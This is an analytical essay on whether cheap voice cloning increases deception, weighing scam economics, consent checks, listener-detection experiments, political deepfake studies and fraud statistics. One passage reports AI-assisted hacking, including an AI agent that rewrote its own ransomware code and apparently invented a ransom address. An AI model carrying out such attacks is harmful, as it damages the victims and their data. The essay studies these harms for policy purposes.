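The charges in that case are allegations, but four Dominican nationals have pleaded guilty in a similar one, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operators of Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme Plead Guilty* (2026). Staff at the call centres involved worked from scripts. Investigators identified more than 400 victims, with an average age of 84 and combined losses of over 5 million dollars. Callers often went back to the same person two or three times, for example to claim that a pregnant woman in the other car had lost her baby.

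The Justice Department's announcements of the two cases do not mention cloned voices. Some of the callers may still have used them, since prosecutors have no particular need to say so. But the method is certainly older than good cloning. The U.S. Department of Justice's *New York Man Pleads Guilty in Connection with Transnational “Grandparent Scam”* describes a man who collected cash for one of these Dominican operations between August 2020 and August 2021.

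### Where the older methods stop

Each of these methods does part of what a voice clone does. A fairer test of premise 1 is which of them can do five things an impostor may want: produce new sentences, use the voice of a private person whom nobody imitates professionally, hold a live conversation, work in many languages, and be ready within minutes. The last row shows a current free cloning model for comparison.

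| Method | New sentences | A private person's voice | Live conversation | Many languages | Ready within minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False caption or slowed footage | No | Only if footage of them exists | No | Only in the caption | Yes |
| Splicing | Only from words already recorded | Only with plenty of recordings | No | No | Simple cuts only |
| Mimic, with or without a mask | Yes | Hardly ever | Yes | Only those the mimic speaks | No |
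| Mimic plus lip-sync software, as in the Obama clip | Yes | Hardly ever | No | Only those the mimic speaks | No |
| Scripted caller with no likeness | Yes | No, the victim supplies the identity | Yes | Only those the caller speaks | Yes |
| Free voice-cloning model (2026) | Yes | Yes, from about three seconds of speech | Yes | Ten, for Qwen3-TTS | Yes |

A brother or an old school friend may do a passable imitation of a private person, and a patient mimic could presumably learn one from recordings. But a scam call centre in another country doesn't have access to those friends and relatives, and training a mimic for each grandmother it targets would not be profitable. Language also limits impersonation. The Dominican call centres had to employ English speakers, and a mimic who does a good Obama in English may be no use for a fake speech in Hindi.

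For public figures, then, premise 1 holds up well. Anyone with ordinary software can make a politician look drunk or attach a false story to real footage, and can do it on the day of the event, as the Pelosi video showed. Someone with more money and time can hire a mimic to add words the politician never said. Premise 1 also holds for the panicked phone call, as long as the caller can stay vague about which grandchild is in trouble and hang up quickly.

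Basic editing and human impersonation largely fail when the fake has to be of one specified private person saying specified words. Someone might want a recording in which a particular headteacher insults her pupils, or might want to phone a finance clerk as the manager she speaks to every week. A caption or a slowed clip won't supply the words, and there may be too few recordings to splice. The clerk is also unlikely to hear a stranger's voice and offer the name of someone she knows. Before cloning, the impostor's best hope was to find somebody who already sounded like the target, and for most targets no such person was available. This limitation covers many more people than the famous fakes suggest, because almost everyone is a private person in this sense.

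## How a lower price changes who makes fakes, and how many

According to premise 2, people who want to deceive others already have the means, so cheaper cloning leads to few extra attempts. That could be true because the price of a voice never stopped impostors, or because the people it did stop had no wish to deceive anyone. Splitting the cost of a fake into parts helps test both explanations, because voice cloning lowers some costs, leaves others unchanged and adds a couple.

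| Part of the cost | Without cloning | With cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A few hundred dollars for a mimic, nothing for a caller who uses his own voice | From nothing to a few dollars |
| Skill | A gift for imitation, or practice with editing software | Almost none |
| Time | However long it takes to find and brief a mimic | Minutes |
| Voice sample | None for a scripted caller, plenty of recordings for splicing | A few seconds of speech, which somebody has to find |
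| Access checks | A mimic may refuse the job | A consent check on some commercial products, none on a downloaded model |
| Distribution | A phone line for fraud, an audience for propaganda | Unchanged |
| Collecting the proceeds | Couriers, bank accounts, false names | Unchanged |

The Dominican call centres would need their couriers just as much even if they had a perfect copy of the grandson's voice. A newcomer with a free voice clone also has to find a way to collect the money without getting caught.

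Cloning a voice takes only three seconds of recorded speech, but finding the right recording takes work. A scammer who wants to call a grandmother as her grandson has to work out who he is, find a recording of him and match it to her phone number. A scammer who uses a script and no cloned voice can skip this research, because the victim supplies the name. Researching a company may be easier, since its website and one recorded talk can identify a manager and provide the voice.

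### What a voice has cost since 2019

Kapoor and Narayanan estimated, without quoting an actual fee, that hiring a mimic cost no more than a few hundred dollars in December 2024. Their estimate applies only to targets famous enough to have a mimic.

Prices for cloning are easier to establish. Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* tested eight tools in June 2024, and NBC News' *AI can steal your voice* gave the prices of six products in March 2025. Between those dates, a student team made a fake video of their own project leader, the chief executive Claudiu Popa, and recorded what they spent. *Deepfake Technology Unveiled* (Kesavarajah, Tahiri and colleagues, 2025) compares their costs with those of Timothy B. Lee, a technology reporter who made a face swap of Mark Zuckerberg in 2019.

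| Date | Product | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Short face-swap video with no cloned voice | 552 US dollars | Kesavarajah and colleagues |
| June 2024 | ElevenLabs | 5 US dollars a month, or 99 for the professional version | Proof News |
| June 2024 | Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo, Veed, VoCloner, Descript | Free, often with limits on length or quality | Proof News |
| 2024 | Fake video with a cloned voice | 154 Canadian dollars, of which 18 for the voice | Kesavarajah and colleagues |
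| March 2025 | ElevenLabs | 5 US dollars | NBC News |
| March 2025 | Resemble AI | 1 US dollar | NBC News |
| March 2025 | Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo, Descript | Free | NBC News |
| 2026 | Qwen3-TTS, an open-weight model | Free to download, but the user needs a computer that can run it | Qwen Team |

Lee's 552 US dollars came to 772 Canadian dollars, so the price of a fake fell by about four-fifths in five years, even though the later one included a cloned voice. The comparison is rough, because the two videos were different jobs and the students' subscriptions would have covered further videos. Still, the voice made up only about a ninth of the students' bill. Without cloning, they would have had to find someone who could imitate Claudiu Popa's voice well.

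Basic voice cloning has been free since early 2023. *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (Lajka, 2023) describes how an Associated Press reporter used a free online model that February to imitate the actors Daniel Craig and Jennifer Lawrence in a few minutes. Since then, cloning has improved mostly in quality, speed and ease of use. People who can't use the software can pay someone else to make a fake. Kesavarajah and colleagues found freelancers offering to make deepfakes for as little as 5 dollars.

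### When a clone pays for itself

Whether a lower price changes a criminal's behaviour depends on what he would otherwise do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scam call costs 20 dollars in labour and succeeds 0.5 percent of the time, and that each success brings in 9,000 dollars. The average call then brings in 45 dollars, for a profit of 25 dollars.

| Method | Cost per call (dollars) | Success rate | Average takings (dollars) | Average profit (dollars) |
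|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script, caller's own voice | 20 | 0.5% | 45 | 25 |
| 1-dollar clone that doubles the success rate | 21 | 1% | 90 | 69 |
| 1-dollar clone that makes no difference | 21 | 0.5% | 45 | 24 |
| 300-dollar mimic who doubles the success rate | 320 | 1% | 90 | −230 |

A more expensive method is worth using when

(p₁ − p₀) × L > c

where p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with it, L is the amount a success brings in, and c is the extra cost per call. The clone pays if it wins more than one extra victim in 9,000 calls. The mimic would have to win more than one in 30, which means lifting the success rate from 0.5 percent to over 3.8 percent. For calls like these, a mimic is never worth hiring. With a million dollars at stake he would pay for himself by winning one extra victim in about 3,300 attempts, and the gang that impersonated Jean-Yves Le Drian was playing for far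 more than that.

The price of voice cloning should be compared with that of the cheapest alternative that works, which for a distress scam is a caller with a script. Cloning costs a dollar more than the script, so the only reason to pay for it is a higher success rate, and experiments are needed to test whether it has one. If ordinary phone scammers never paid 300 dollars for an imitation, it matters little that cloning cuts the price to 1 dollar, or that they could have hired a mimic all along.

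The fall in the price of voice cloning does make a real difference when the victim knows the impersonated person's voice well, because a script alone isn't enough to fool them.

Research costs can also cancel the gain. If finding the grandson's voice and matching it to the right phone number took 30 dollars of extra labour, the clone that doubles the success rate would earn 39 dollars a call instead of 69. If research cost more than 44 dollars a call, the script would again earn more than the clone.

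### Old offenders with a new tool, and new offenders

Cheaper cloning can lead to substitution, where people who already deceive others switch tools. It can also lead to expansion, where the number of attempts rises because new people start or experienced criminals pursue targets they used to leave alone. Substitution alone leaves the number of attempts about the same, so harm rises only if the clones succeed more often or bring in more money. Premise 2 in effect assumes that nearly all the change is substitution.

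Cheaper voice cloning can lead existing criminals to target more people. At 20 dollars a call and a success rate of 0.5 percent, a family is worth calling only if success would bring in more than 4,000 dollars. If a 1-dollar clone doubles the success rate, that threshold drops to 2,100 dollars, and poorer families become worth calling. Call centres might still not hire staff to reach them, because labour remains by far the largest cost in the example. Software that held the whole conversation would lower the threshold much more than a cloned voice does, even if it didn't imitate anyone's voice.

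Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, used voice cloning to illustrate how a research advance leads to harm. They argued that the form of a release determines who gains access. Published code or a trained model mostly helps people who have some technical skill. A finished product also helps people with almost none, and people with weak motives, who might deceive others just for fun. Publicity can also give the idea to criminals who hadn't thought of it.

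Turning a model into a product has since become easier. Someone only has to put an open-weight model behind a simple web page, and the free tool that Eric Lawrence tried ran entirely in his browser.

Ovadya and Whittlestone also asked what turns a first attempt into regular use. Phone scammers already had a routine that a cloned voice could fit into, and callers in the United States could easily fake the number on the victim's screen. Both favour quick adoption by professionals. But criminals keep using a tool only if they can tell that it pays. At the invented success rates, 200 calls would produce one victim without the clone and two with it, a difference that a lone caller could easily put down to luck. A large call centre would notice the difference much sooner because it makes more calls.

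If the tool does prove effective, the change is hard to undo because people rarely lose access to a technology once they have it. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an "access ratchet". They were also cautious about capabilities that nobody had yet misused, such as Face2Face, a method for changing a speaker's expressions in live video. It had existed for three years without becoming an easy-to-use product, which they thought made harmful use much less likely. The lack of misuse during that time shows little about what would happen once such a product was available.

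### ElevenLabs in early 2023

The first weeks of ElevenLabs were close to a natural test of who makes fakes when money and skill no longer matter. Anonymous users could clone voices for free at first, Lajka reported. Besides the rants in celebrity voices on 4chan, people circulated a fake Bill Gates saying that the Covid-19 vaccine causes AIDS, and a fake Hillary Clinton reading an attack on transgender people. Somebody took real footage of Joe Biden announcing tanks for Ukraine, added the same attack in his voice, and matched his lips to it. That video drew hundreds of thousands of views. Most Twitter users recognised that Biden was unlikely to have said it, though some seemed to believe it or were unsure.

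Few of these people would probably have hired a mimic. This was expansion by the weakly motivated users whom Ovadya and Whittlestone had described, and it counts against premise 2 as a general claim. It is weaker evidence of harm, because the tool was a novelty, many of the fakes were obvious, and the targets were among the most famous people alive, whom mimics could already imitate. The pranksters on 4chan also didn't need to collect any money.

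ElevenLabs responded by limiting cloning to users who gave payment details, and said it could trace any clip to the account that made it. These measures would put off some pranksters, but they could not affect the free models that were already online.

### Consent checks in 2025

A company can make misuse harder by checking that the speaker has agreed to the cloning. In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a review of six products, and found that four did not do enough. Those four, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, asked users only to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Descript and Resemble AI did more, but a determined user could get round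 their checks too. Thomas Claburn of The Register noted that four of the six companies opened an account for anyone who gave a name and an email address.

Proof News had found much the same the year before. Of the eight tools it tested, only Respeecher, which sells to film and game studios, seemed to verify permission, through a signed agreement. Sabba Keynejad, a co-founder of Veed, dismissed one weakness the testers found in his product, arguing that anyone intent on harm would already have got the clone from another company. This argument suits Veed's commercial interests, but it is largely right about determined users. If one company checks for permission, they will mostly go to another, or use an open-weight model with no checks.

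Small obstacles probably deter impulsive users more than determined ones, and a free, instant product attracts many impulsive users. So consent checks may well reduce pranks and harassment while hardly affecting organised fraud.

Some safeguards also protect the wrong people, if the aim is to limit what cloning adds. ElevenLabs blocks the cloning of "no-go" voices. In June 2024 the list covered election candidates in the United States and Britain, and by the following March hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. Public figures have good reason to want this protection, but mimics and editors could already fake them. Cloning makes the biggest difference for people such as a headteacher or somebody's grandson, whom the list does not cover.

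### Propaganda and the price of an audience

The most detailed estimate of how much cheaper fakes have become is for text. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) estimated how much a propagandist saves by having a language model write social media posts. Musser used job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations to put wages at 1.41 to 9.53 dollars an hour and output at 5 to 25 posts an hour. Based on those ranges, a post written by a person costs 44 cents on average.

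The propagandist can instead have a model draft the posts and pay someone to approve or reject them. Reviewing is faster than writing, but the reviewer wastes time on bad drafts. If reviewing is four times as fast, the method breaks even when roughly one draft in four is usable. Musser didn't know the true speed, so he ran the calculation 10,000 times with values between twice and ten times as fast, and the break-even point averaged 25 percent. A model whose drafts were usable three-quarters of the time would save about $3 million over 10 million posts, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. The largest saving was about 70 percent of the cost of writing.

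The usual reply is that writing isn't the main expense, and Musser concedes in a footnote that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than the content. If content made up, hypothetically, a fifth of an operation's budget, cutting content costs by 70 percent would reduce the whole budget by only 14 percent. The reply is even stronger for a faked recording, because a campaign may want millions of posts but needs only one good clip of a candidate.

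For organised propaganda, then, premise 2 holds up well where money is concerned. Axios' *Why the deepfakes threat is shallow* (2019) had reported a similar view among security experts years earlier, that deepfakes gave propagandists little advantage over simpler disinformation. Convenience may matter more than money. Musser observed that deepfakes remained a minor part of Russian operations long after the technology existed, and suggested that easier tools change propagandists' habits more than better ones do.

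Distribution matters much less in fraud, where the bottleneck is collecting the money.

Musser's model also estimates how much free alternatives weaken a company's controls. If the only usable language model belonged to a company that monitored its customers, good monitoring could cost a propagandist up to about 3.5 million dollars over 10 million posts. If an open model 90 percent as reliable were also available, that figure would fall below 250,000 dollars because the propagandist would switch to it. These amounts apply to text, but a scammer could also switch from a monitored voice service to a free download.

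### Old attacks, more often: a parallel from hacking

Recent computer crime helps test whether a tool that makes nothing new possible can still lead to more abuse. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the attackers combined software built to let organisations test their own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The software directs a language model through an attack with little human help.

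The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. But the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Competent hackers could already do all of this, but a sceptic who concluded in August that AI added little to hacking would have underestimated how many attacks were coming.

The timing also suggests that attacks can increase for weeks before the rise is visible. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software makers were releasing fixes at record rates on 22 September, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Experts still saw no matching rise in early November. These statements don't measure quite the same thing as the NCSC's later one, so the comparison is imperfect. A delay of weeks can't explain a lack of evidence about cheap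 voice cloning, which has been around for almost four years, though slow or incomplete reporting of fraud might.

The parallel is weakest on labour. A hacking agent does most of the attacker's work, whereas a cloned voice is only one part of a call that somebody usually still has to make. In the worked example, the agent would remove most of the 20-dollar cost, while the clone would add 1 dollar. Defenders are also better placed against hackers, because they can repair software and because AI-driven attacks are "noisy", leaving many traces that a security team can spot. A grandmother's telephone keeps no comparable record, and defenders can't fix her ability to recognise a voice as they would fix software.

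The rise in hacking also doesn't prove that newcomers caused it. The NCSC's announcement gave no count of attacks and did not separate new offenders from existing ones. CrowdStrike, a security company, told Johnson it was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI. That sounds more like experienced criminals working faster than like newcomers.

The best hint that AI lets newcomers carry out attacks comes from JadePuffer, a ransomware attack in which an AI agent rewrote its own attack code in 31 seconds. A specialist at Sysdig, which uncovered the attack, said that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). But the attack also made the victim's data impossible to recover, even if the victim paid, and the AI may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom.

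## Whether a cloned voice deceives people more than a cruder fake

According to premise 3, a cloned voice makes each attempt at deception only slightly more likely to succeed. That depends on three separate questions: whether listeners can tell a clone from a real human voice, whether they take it for the person it imitates, and whether they then believe the message or do what the caller asks. For example, an AI narrator may sound perfectly human without sounding like anyone the listener knows, while a stranger sobbing on a bad line may persuade a grandparent to send money despite sounding nothing like the grandson.

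### Telling a clone from a real voice

A few years ago people caught most synthetic speech. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) played real and synthetic clips in English and Mandarin to 529 people, who picked out the synthetic ones 73 percent of the time. They did only slightly better after hearing examples of fakes. But the synthetic clips imitated just one speaker in each language, and the software was less advanced than the best commercial tools.

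Three later experiments tested clones made with ElevenLabs. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans and played single clips, averaging about five seconds, to 300 people, who judged whether each voice was real. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used 40 speakers. Fifty British listeners judged the real voices and their clones, and another 50 judged the same clips mixed with AI voices that imitated nobody.

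In the smallest experiment, reported in *From One Stolen Utterance*, researchers at Zhejiang University in China cloned each speaker's voice from one clip of less than 15 seconds. They then played 100 pairs of recordings, one real and one cloned, to 30 students and staff.

The share of clones that pass as real means little by itself, because suspicious listeners reject real people too.

| Experiment | Listeners | Clones judged real | Real voices judged real |
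|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with generic AI voices added | 50 | 70% | 72% |
| Wang and colleagues, ElevenLabs clones | 30 | 68% | 69% |

In the last three rows, listeners could hardly tell cloned voices from real ones. They could still often recognise generic AI voices, which passed as human only 39 percent of the time when Lavan and colleagues mixed them with cloned and real voices. Copying a particular person seems to make a synthetic voice sound more human.

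Barrington and colleagues' listeners did noticeably better than Lavan and colleagues' listeners, probably because the recordings differed. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from every clip, real or cloned, and regenerated clones that had audible faults. They also gave the cloning software about four minutes of each speaker's voice. Barrington and colleagues left the ums and mouth clicks in their real clips. Their listeners all correctly classified six clips, all of real people, five of whom were speaking without a script.

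In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 57 percent for sentences read aloud and 77 percent for unscripted speech. Barrington and colleagues therefore suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions and keeping the conversation going. However, the unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the follow-up was too small to separate the two effects. Unlike a live caller, someone who sends a recorded message can pick the best of several takes.

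The free tools of the time were less convincing. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, clones from two open text-to-speech models passed as real 52 and 62 percent of the time, and clones from two voice-conversion models did so 35 and 38 percent of the time.

Free models have since improved. The three-person panel described earlier still identified most of Qwen3-TTS's clones, but they had the genuine recording for comparison. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), listeners could not tell AI voices from real ones. A short training session changed how their brains responded to the two kinds of speech but did not improve their answers.

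In nearly all these experiments, the researchers warned people to expect fakes. Real phone calls come with no such warning, and Barrington and colleagues suggest that people on them may pay less attention and be easier to fool. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) studied what people notice without a warning. They gave 200 people short real and fake speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump and asked only what came to mind.

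Participants voiced suspicion about 13 percent of the fake audio clips, which used synthetic voices, and about 9 percent of the real ones. For video with sound, the figures were 32 and 6 percent. So a synthetic voice alone attracted little more suspicion than a real one, but fakes attracted much more when participants could also see the altered picture. Participants who voiced no suspicion did not necessarily believe the clips, but a phone scammer mainly needs the listener not to become suspicious.

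### Taking the clone for a particular person

To impersonate someone, a cloned voice has to sound like that person, not just sound human. In the other half of their study, Barrington and colleagues played two clips in a row to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The clips contained different words, and nobody told the listeners that some voices were artificial.

| Pair of clips | Median share of pairs judged to be the same person |
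|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of the same person | 83% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11% |

The bottom row is a rough stand-in for an impostor without cloning. Software picked the voice most like the first one from the other speakers, and even this closest match passed only about one time in nine. Those speakers weren't trying to imitate anyone, so a gifted mimic would do better. But a scam call centre is unlikely to have an employee who sounds as much like a given grandson as the best match among some 200 people.

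The Chinese listeners, who knew that some recordings were clones, were fooled less often. They accepted ElevenLabs' clones as the same speaker 67 percent of the time, and clones from the four free tools between 43 and 62 percent of the time.

In both experiments, the listeners didn't know the speakers personally and had recently heard the real voice. A mother who gets a call can compare it only with her memory of her son's voice, but that memory comes from decades of conversation. She may notice a wrong turn of phrase that a stranger would miss. She may also hear what she expects if the screen shows his number. Lavan and colleagues mention their earlier work, in which people rated a clone of a familiar voice more favourably the more it resembled the original. That suggests likeness matters most when the victim knows the speaker well.

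### The clone against the mimic

Premise 3 depends on how much more convincing a cloned voice is than the older methods, and one of Groh and colleagues' experiments tested this directly. They made two versions of each of 16 fake speeches by Biden and Trump. Both versions used lip-sync video, but one used a professional voice actor and the other used a text-to-speech system trained on the president's own voice. They showed 302 people a selection of these, mixed with real speeches and other fakes, and asked which were fabricated.

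People caught the fakes with a voice actor 83 percent of the time and those with a synthetic voice 72 percent of the time, so the synthetic voice fooled them about two-thirds more often (28 percent against 17 percent). If success rates in real deception rose by that much, premise 3 would be false. However, when Groh and colleagues tested the 16 speeches one at a time, the synthetic voice was reliably more deceptive in only five.

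It isn't clear whether the experiment overstates or understates how well cloned voices deceive people compared with human impressions. The software was trained on two of the most recorded men in the world, and a clone built from three seconds of a stranger's speech might be less convincing. An exceptional impressionist might also be more convincing than the actors in the experiment. On the other hand, the system dates from 2023, so newer ones may be better, and most people, unlike presidents, have no impressionists who imitate them.

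The picture affects how convincing a voice is. In another of the experiments, 206 people judged whether real footage of the presidents carried the speaker's own voice or an actor's. They recognised the actors about 85 percent of the time when they heard only the sound, but about 75 percent of the time when they could also see the footage. A flawless picture makes a mediocre imitation harder to detect, although the unprompted experiment showed that a faulty picture makes people suspect the whole clip. Better lip-sync software should therefore make both mimics and cloned voices more convincing.

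### Whether people believe political fakes

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) ran the experiment that bears most directly on the argument that older tools suffice, published as *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. In autumn 2020 they hired a professional impersonator of the US senator Elizabeth Warren to act out several invented scandals, such as an offensive remark caught on camera. They turned each performance into a deepfake video, an audio clip in the impersonator's own voice, and a text headline. They also made a comic skit that openly presented her as an impersonator.

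A representative sample of Americans then scrolled through a news feed that contained one of these items, a real attack advert against Warren, or nothing about her. The study's two experiments had 5,724 respondents in total. The deepfake video deceived 42 percent of those who saw it, the audio 44 percent and the text 42 percent, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, an account from the university where Lucas works. These figures are statistically indistinguishable.

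An early draft, reported by Nieman Lab, had slightly different figures: 47 percent for video, 48 for audio, 43 for text and 30 for the skit. In that draft, people who saw the deepfake rated Warren about 4.5 points lower on a 100-point scale than people who saw nothing about her. The text and audio versions lowered her rating by about the same amount.

This is good evidence that a political lie doesn't need a convincing recording. It is much weaker evidence about cloning, because the audio used a skilled human impersonator of Warren, not a cloned voice. A false headline can match a good impression, but the study didn't test how a clone compares with either. The skit also did markedly worse than the disguised versions, so a fake is less effective when it is obviously crude.

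Although the experiment is six years old, its audio result is less outdated than its video result. The fake audio used a human voice, so newer cloning could improve only its likeness to Warren. Video generators have improved far more since 2020.

The second part of the study suggests why a better voice might not help much in politics. The same respondents sorted eight news clips into real and fake. Some 89 percent spotted a deepfake in which Trump announced his resignation, but only 21 percent spotted one in which Hillary Clinton made a dull point about her opponent's tax plan. People were less likely to believe more explosive claims. Fraudsters rarely have this problem, since their requests, such as to pay an invoice by Friday, are usually mundane.

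Evidence on whether video persuades people more than text seems contradictory at first. According to Groh and colleagues, Wittenberg and colleagues found in 2021 that people were more likely to believe an event had happened if they watched it than if they read about it, but that video did little more than text to change their opinions. Yet in the first of Groh and colleagues' own experiments, 501 recruited participants correctly told real speeches from fake ones 57 percent of the time from a transcript, 81 percent from audio and 86 percent from video with sound.

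Both results make sense if people use the voice and picture as evidence. A genuine recording contains many details that suggest it is real, while a poor fake contains many that count against it, and better fakes remove those flaws. The fakes in that first experiment used voice actors. When Groh and colleagues switched to synthetic voices, in an experiment with 1,006 people, accuracy fell to 65 percent for audio and 74 percent for video but stayed at 58 percent for transcripts. Part of the drop may come from the procedure, because only the first group knew that half the items were fake and learned the right answer after each one. Still, with synthetic voices, people were only slightly more accurate when they heard the speech than when they read it.

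Even a fake that people doubt can mislead them. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, showed 802 Austrians one of four versions of an interview with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One was genuine. The other three carried a caption claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine:

- The relabelled version added the caption to the genuine video.
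- The cheapfake also cut in words she had spoken in other interviews.
- The deepfake used an app to match her lips to a new statement, which a German voice imitator had recorded.

| Version | Credibility of the video (1 to 7) | Belief that she favours Christian refugees (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Relabelled | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Cheapfake | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Deepfake | 2.4 | 4.0 |

The deepfake was easily the least credible video, yet it left people with about as much false belief as the cheapfake, and the small difference between the two could be chance. Only the deepfake reliably worsened people's opinion of von der Leyen compared with the genuine video. Here too, the deepfake used a mimic's voice, while the cheapfake used von der Leyen's own. A good clone might have made the deepfake more credible, but credibility did not explain who came away misinformed, so a clone may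 have increased false belief only slightly.

Text-only fakes did no damage in Dan's experiment, unlike in the Warren one, possibly because Dan's politician was fictitious and people had no existing opinion to rely on. Dan also found that a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes removed it.

*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* compared political deepfakes with text and synthetic audio in an experiment with 443 people. A first-year student made the videos quickly, at the researchers' request, with easily available software. The videos planted false memories of events involving Irish politicians, but they did not consistently work better than text, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*.

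The damage may also be brief. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2021 experiment with over 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Fake videos hurt politicians' reputations even when viewers doubted them, but the effect faded within a week. Even brief damage could matter just before an election.

Public scepticism may have offset some of the technical progress. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) summarises a review of 24 trials with more than 33,000 participants, which found that people now judge deepfakes less credible than they did a few years ago, while false text written by AI has become more convincing. This supports premise 3 for political video, and also premise 4. We can infer little from it about phone calls, where the victim isn't browsing a feed full of obvious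 AI pictures and may never consider that the voice could be fake.

The evidence on political persuasion supports premise 3 reasonably well. Synthetic voices are harder to detect than mimics, but the experiments show little sign that harder-to-detect fakes persuade many more people.

### From a convincing voice to a successful scam

None of these experiments measured whether anyone sent money. The most important number for fraud is how much more often a scam call succeeds with a cloned voice than the same call does without one, and neither a listening test nor a political experiment can supply it. A simple breakdown shows why:

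p = u + s × m

Here p is the share of calls that succeed, u is the share of people who would pay whatever the caller sounded like, s is the share who would pay only if the voice seemed right, and m is the chance that the voice seems right to them. Cloning mainly raises m. Going by Barrington and colleagues' identity test, m might rise from about 0.1 for a stranger with a similar voice to about 0.8 for a clone. The success rate would then rise by 0.7 × s, but the listening experiments don't measure s.

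With invented values for u and s, the same improvement in the voice has very different effects:

| Situation | Would pay regardless (u) | Would pay only if the voice seems right (s) | Success with a similar-sounding stranger | Success with a clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress call, few victims judge the voice | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.51% | 0.58% |
| Distress call, more victims judge the voice | 0.5% | 1% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
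| Finance staff who rely on recognising the manager | 0% | 20% | 2% | 16% |

A grandmother who believes her grandson is in a police cell may not compare voices at all, and if she does notice something wrong, the caller has an excuse ready. A perfect clone adds little in that case. It helps the scammer more when she would otherwise have hung up because the caller didn't sound like her grandson. Cloning could barely change the success rate of distress scams or double it, depending on how many people would otherwise hang up for that reason.

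The breakdown also treats the voice only as a test that the caller has to pass, and so omits the fear it might cause. Hearing what seems to be her own grandson screaming might frighten a woman far more than a stranger's sobs would, and stop her from thinking at all. Cloning would then raise u as well. Experiments like Lavan and colleagues', in which calm volunteers rate sentences about rainbows, can't measure that effect.

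Voice cloning poses the greatest risk to people whose only precaution is listening to the voice. A calm, careful finance officer who knows her manager's voice may listen for anything odd in a call. Before good cloning, that habit protected her from almost every stranger, but now a good clone can reassure her that the request is genuine. If her firm requires her to ring the manager back on a known number, the quality of the voice makes no difference, because she will discover the fraud either way.

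So a cloned voice that listeners can't tell from the real one isn't necessarily more harmful than an imperfect one. Perfecting a clone can leave the rate of successful deception unchanged if victims weren't judging the voice or if they check by other means. That rate can also rise steeply while clones are still imperfect, because a voice that passes as real four times in five is much more convincing than one that passes once in ten.

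A field test could settle much of this question, but it would be hard to run on the public. If the true success rates were 0.5 percent without a clone and 1 percent with one, as in the earlier example of when a clone pays for itself, researchers would need about 4,700 calls of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to frighten thousands of people without their consent, because asking beforehand would spoil the test.

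This would be much easier to test in an office. Many firms already send their staff fake phishing emails, and they could do the same with phone calls, some in a colleague's cloned voice and some in a stranger's. If the true rates were close to 2 and 16 percent, 60 or 70 calls of each kind would be enough to detect the difference. But the result would apply to finance staff and might not hold for grandparents.

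## Impersonation fraud before and after good voice cloning

Scammers have had good, cheap voice cloning since January 2023. If it makes fraud much more profitable, the effect should be visible in fraud statistics by now. A rise in total fraud isn't enough evidence, because fraud was rising anyway. A better test is to compare scams where the victim knows the impersonated person's voice with scams where the victim doesn't, since cloning mainly helps scammers pose as someone the victim knows.

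Most of the usable figures come from two American agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gathers fraud reports from consumers and organisations, and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes complaints about online crime.

### Scammers posing as relatives and friends

Losses to this kind of fraud were rising quickly years before good voice cloning. Americans reported losing $41 million to people posing as relatives or friends in the year to late 2018, up from $26 million the year before, according to the FTC. The typical loss was $2,000, but victims aged 70 and over who mailed cash typically lost $9,000. In about half of these cases, the caller claimed to be in jail or other legal trouble. Because losses rose 58 percent in a year without good cloning, a similar rise after 2023 would not prove that cloning caused it.

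The number of reports has not risen since 2022, the last year before good cloning. These figures come from the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025):

| Who the scammer posed as | Reports in 2022 | Reports in 2023 | Reports in 2024 | Change, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A relative or friend | 37,340 | 33,759 | 34,377 | −8% |
| A business | 399,753 | 475,110 | 450,104 | +13% |
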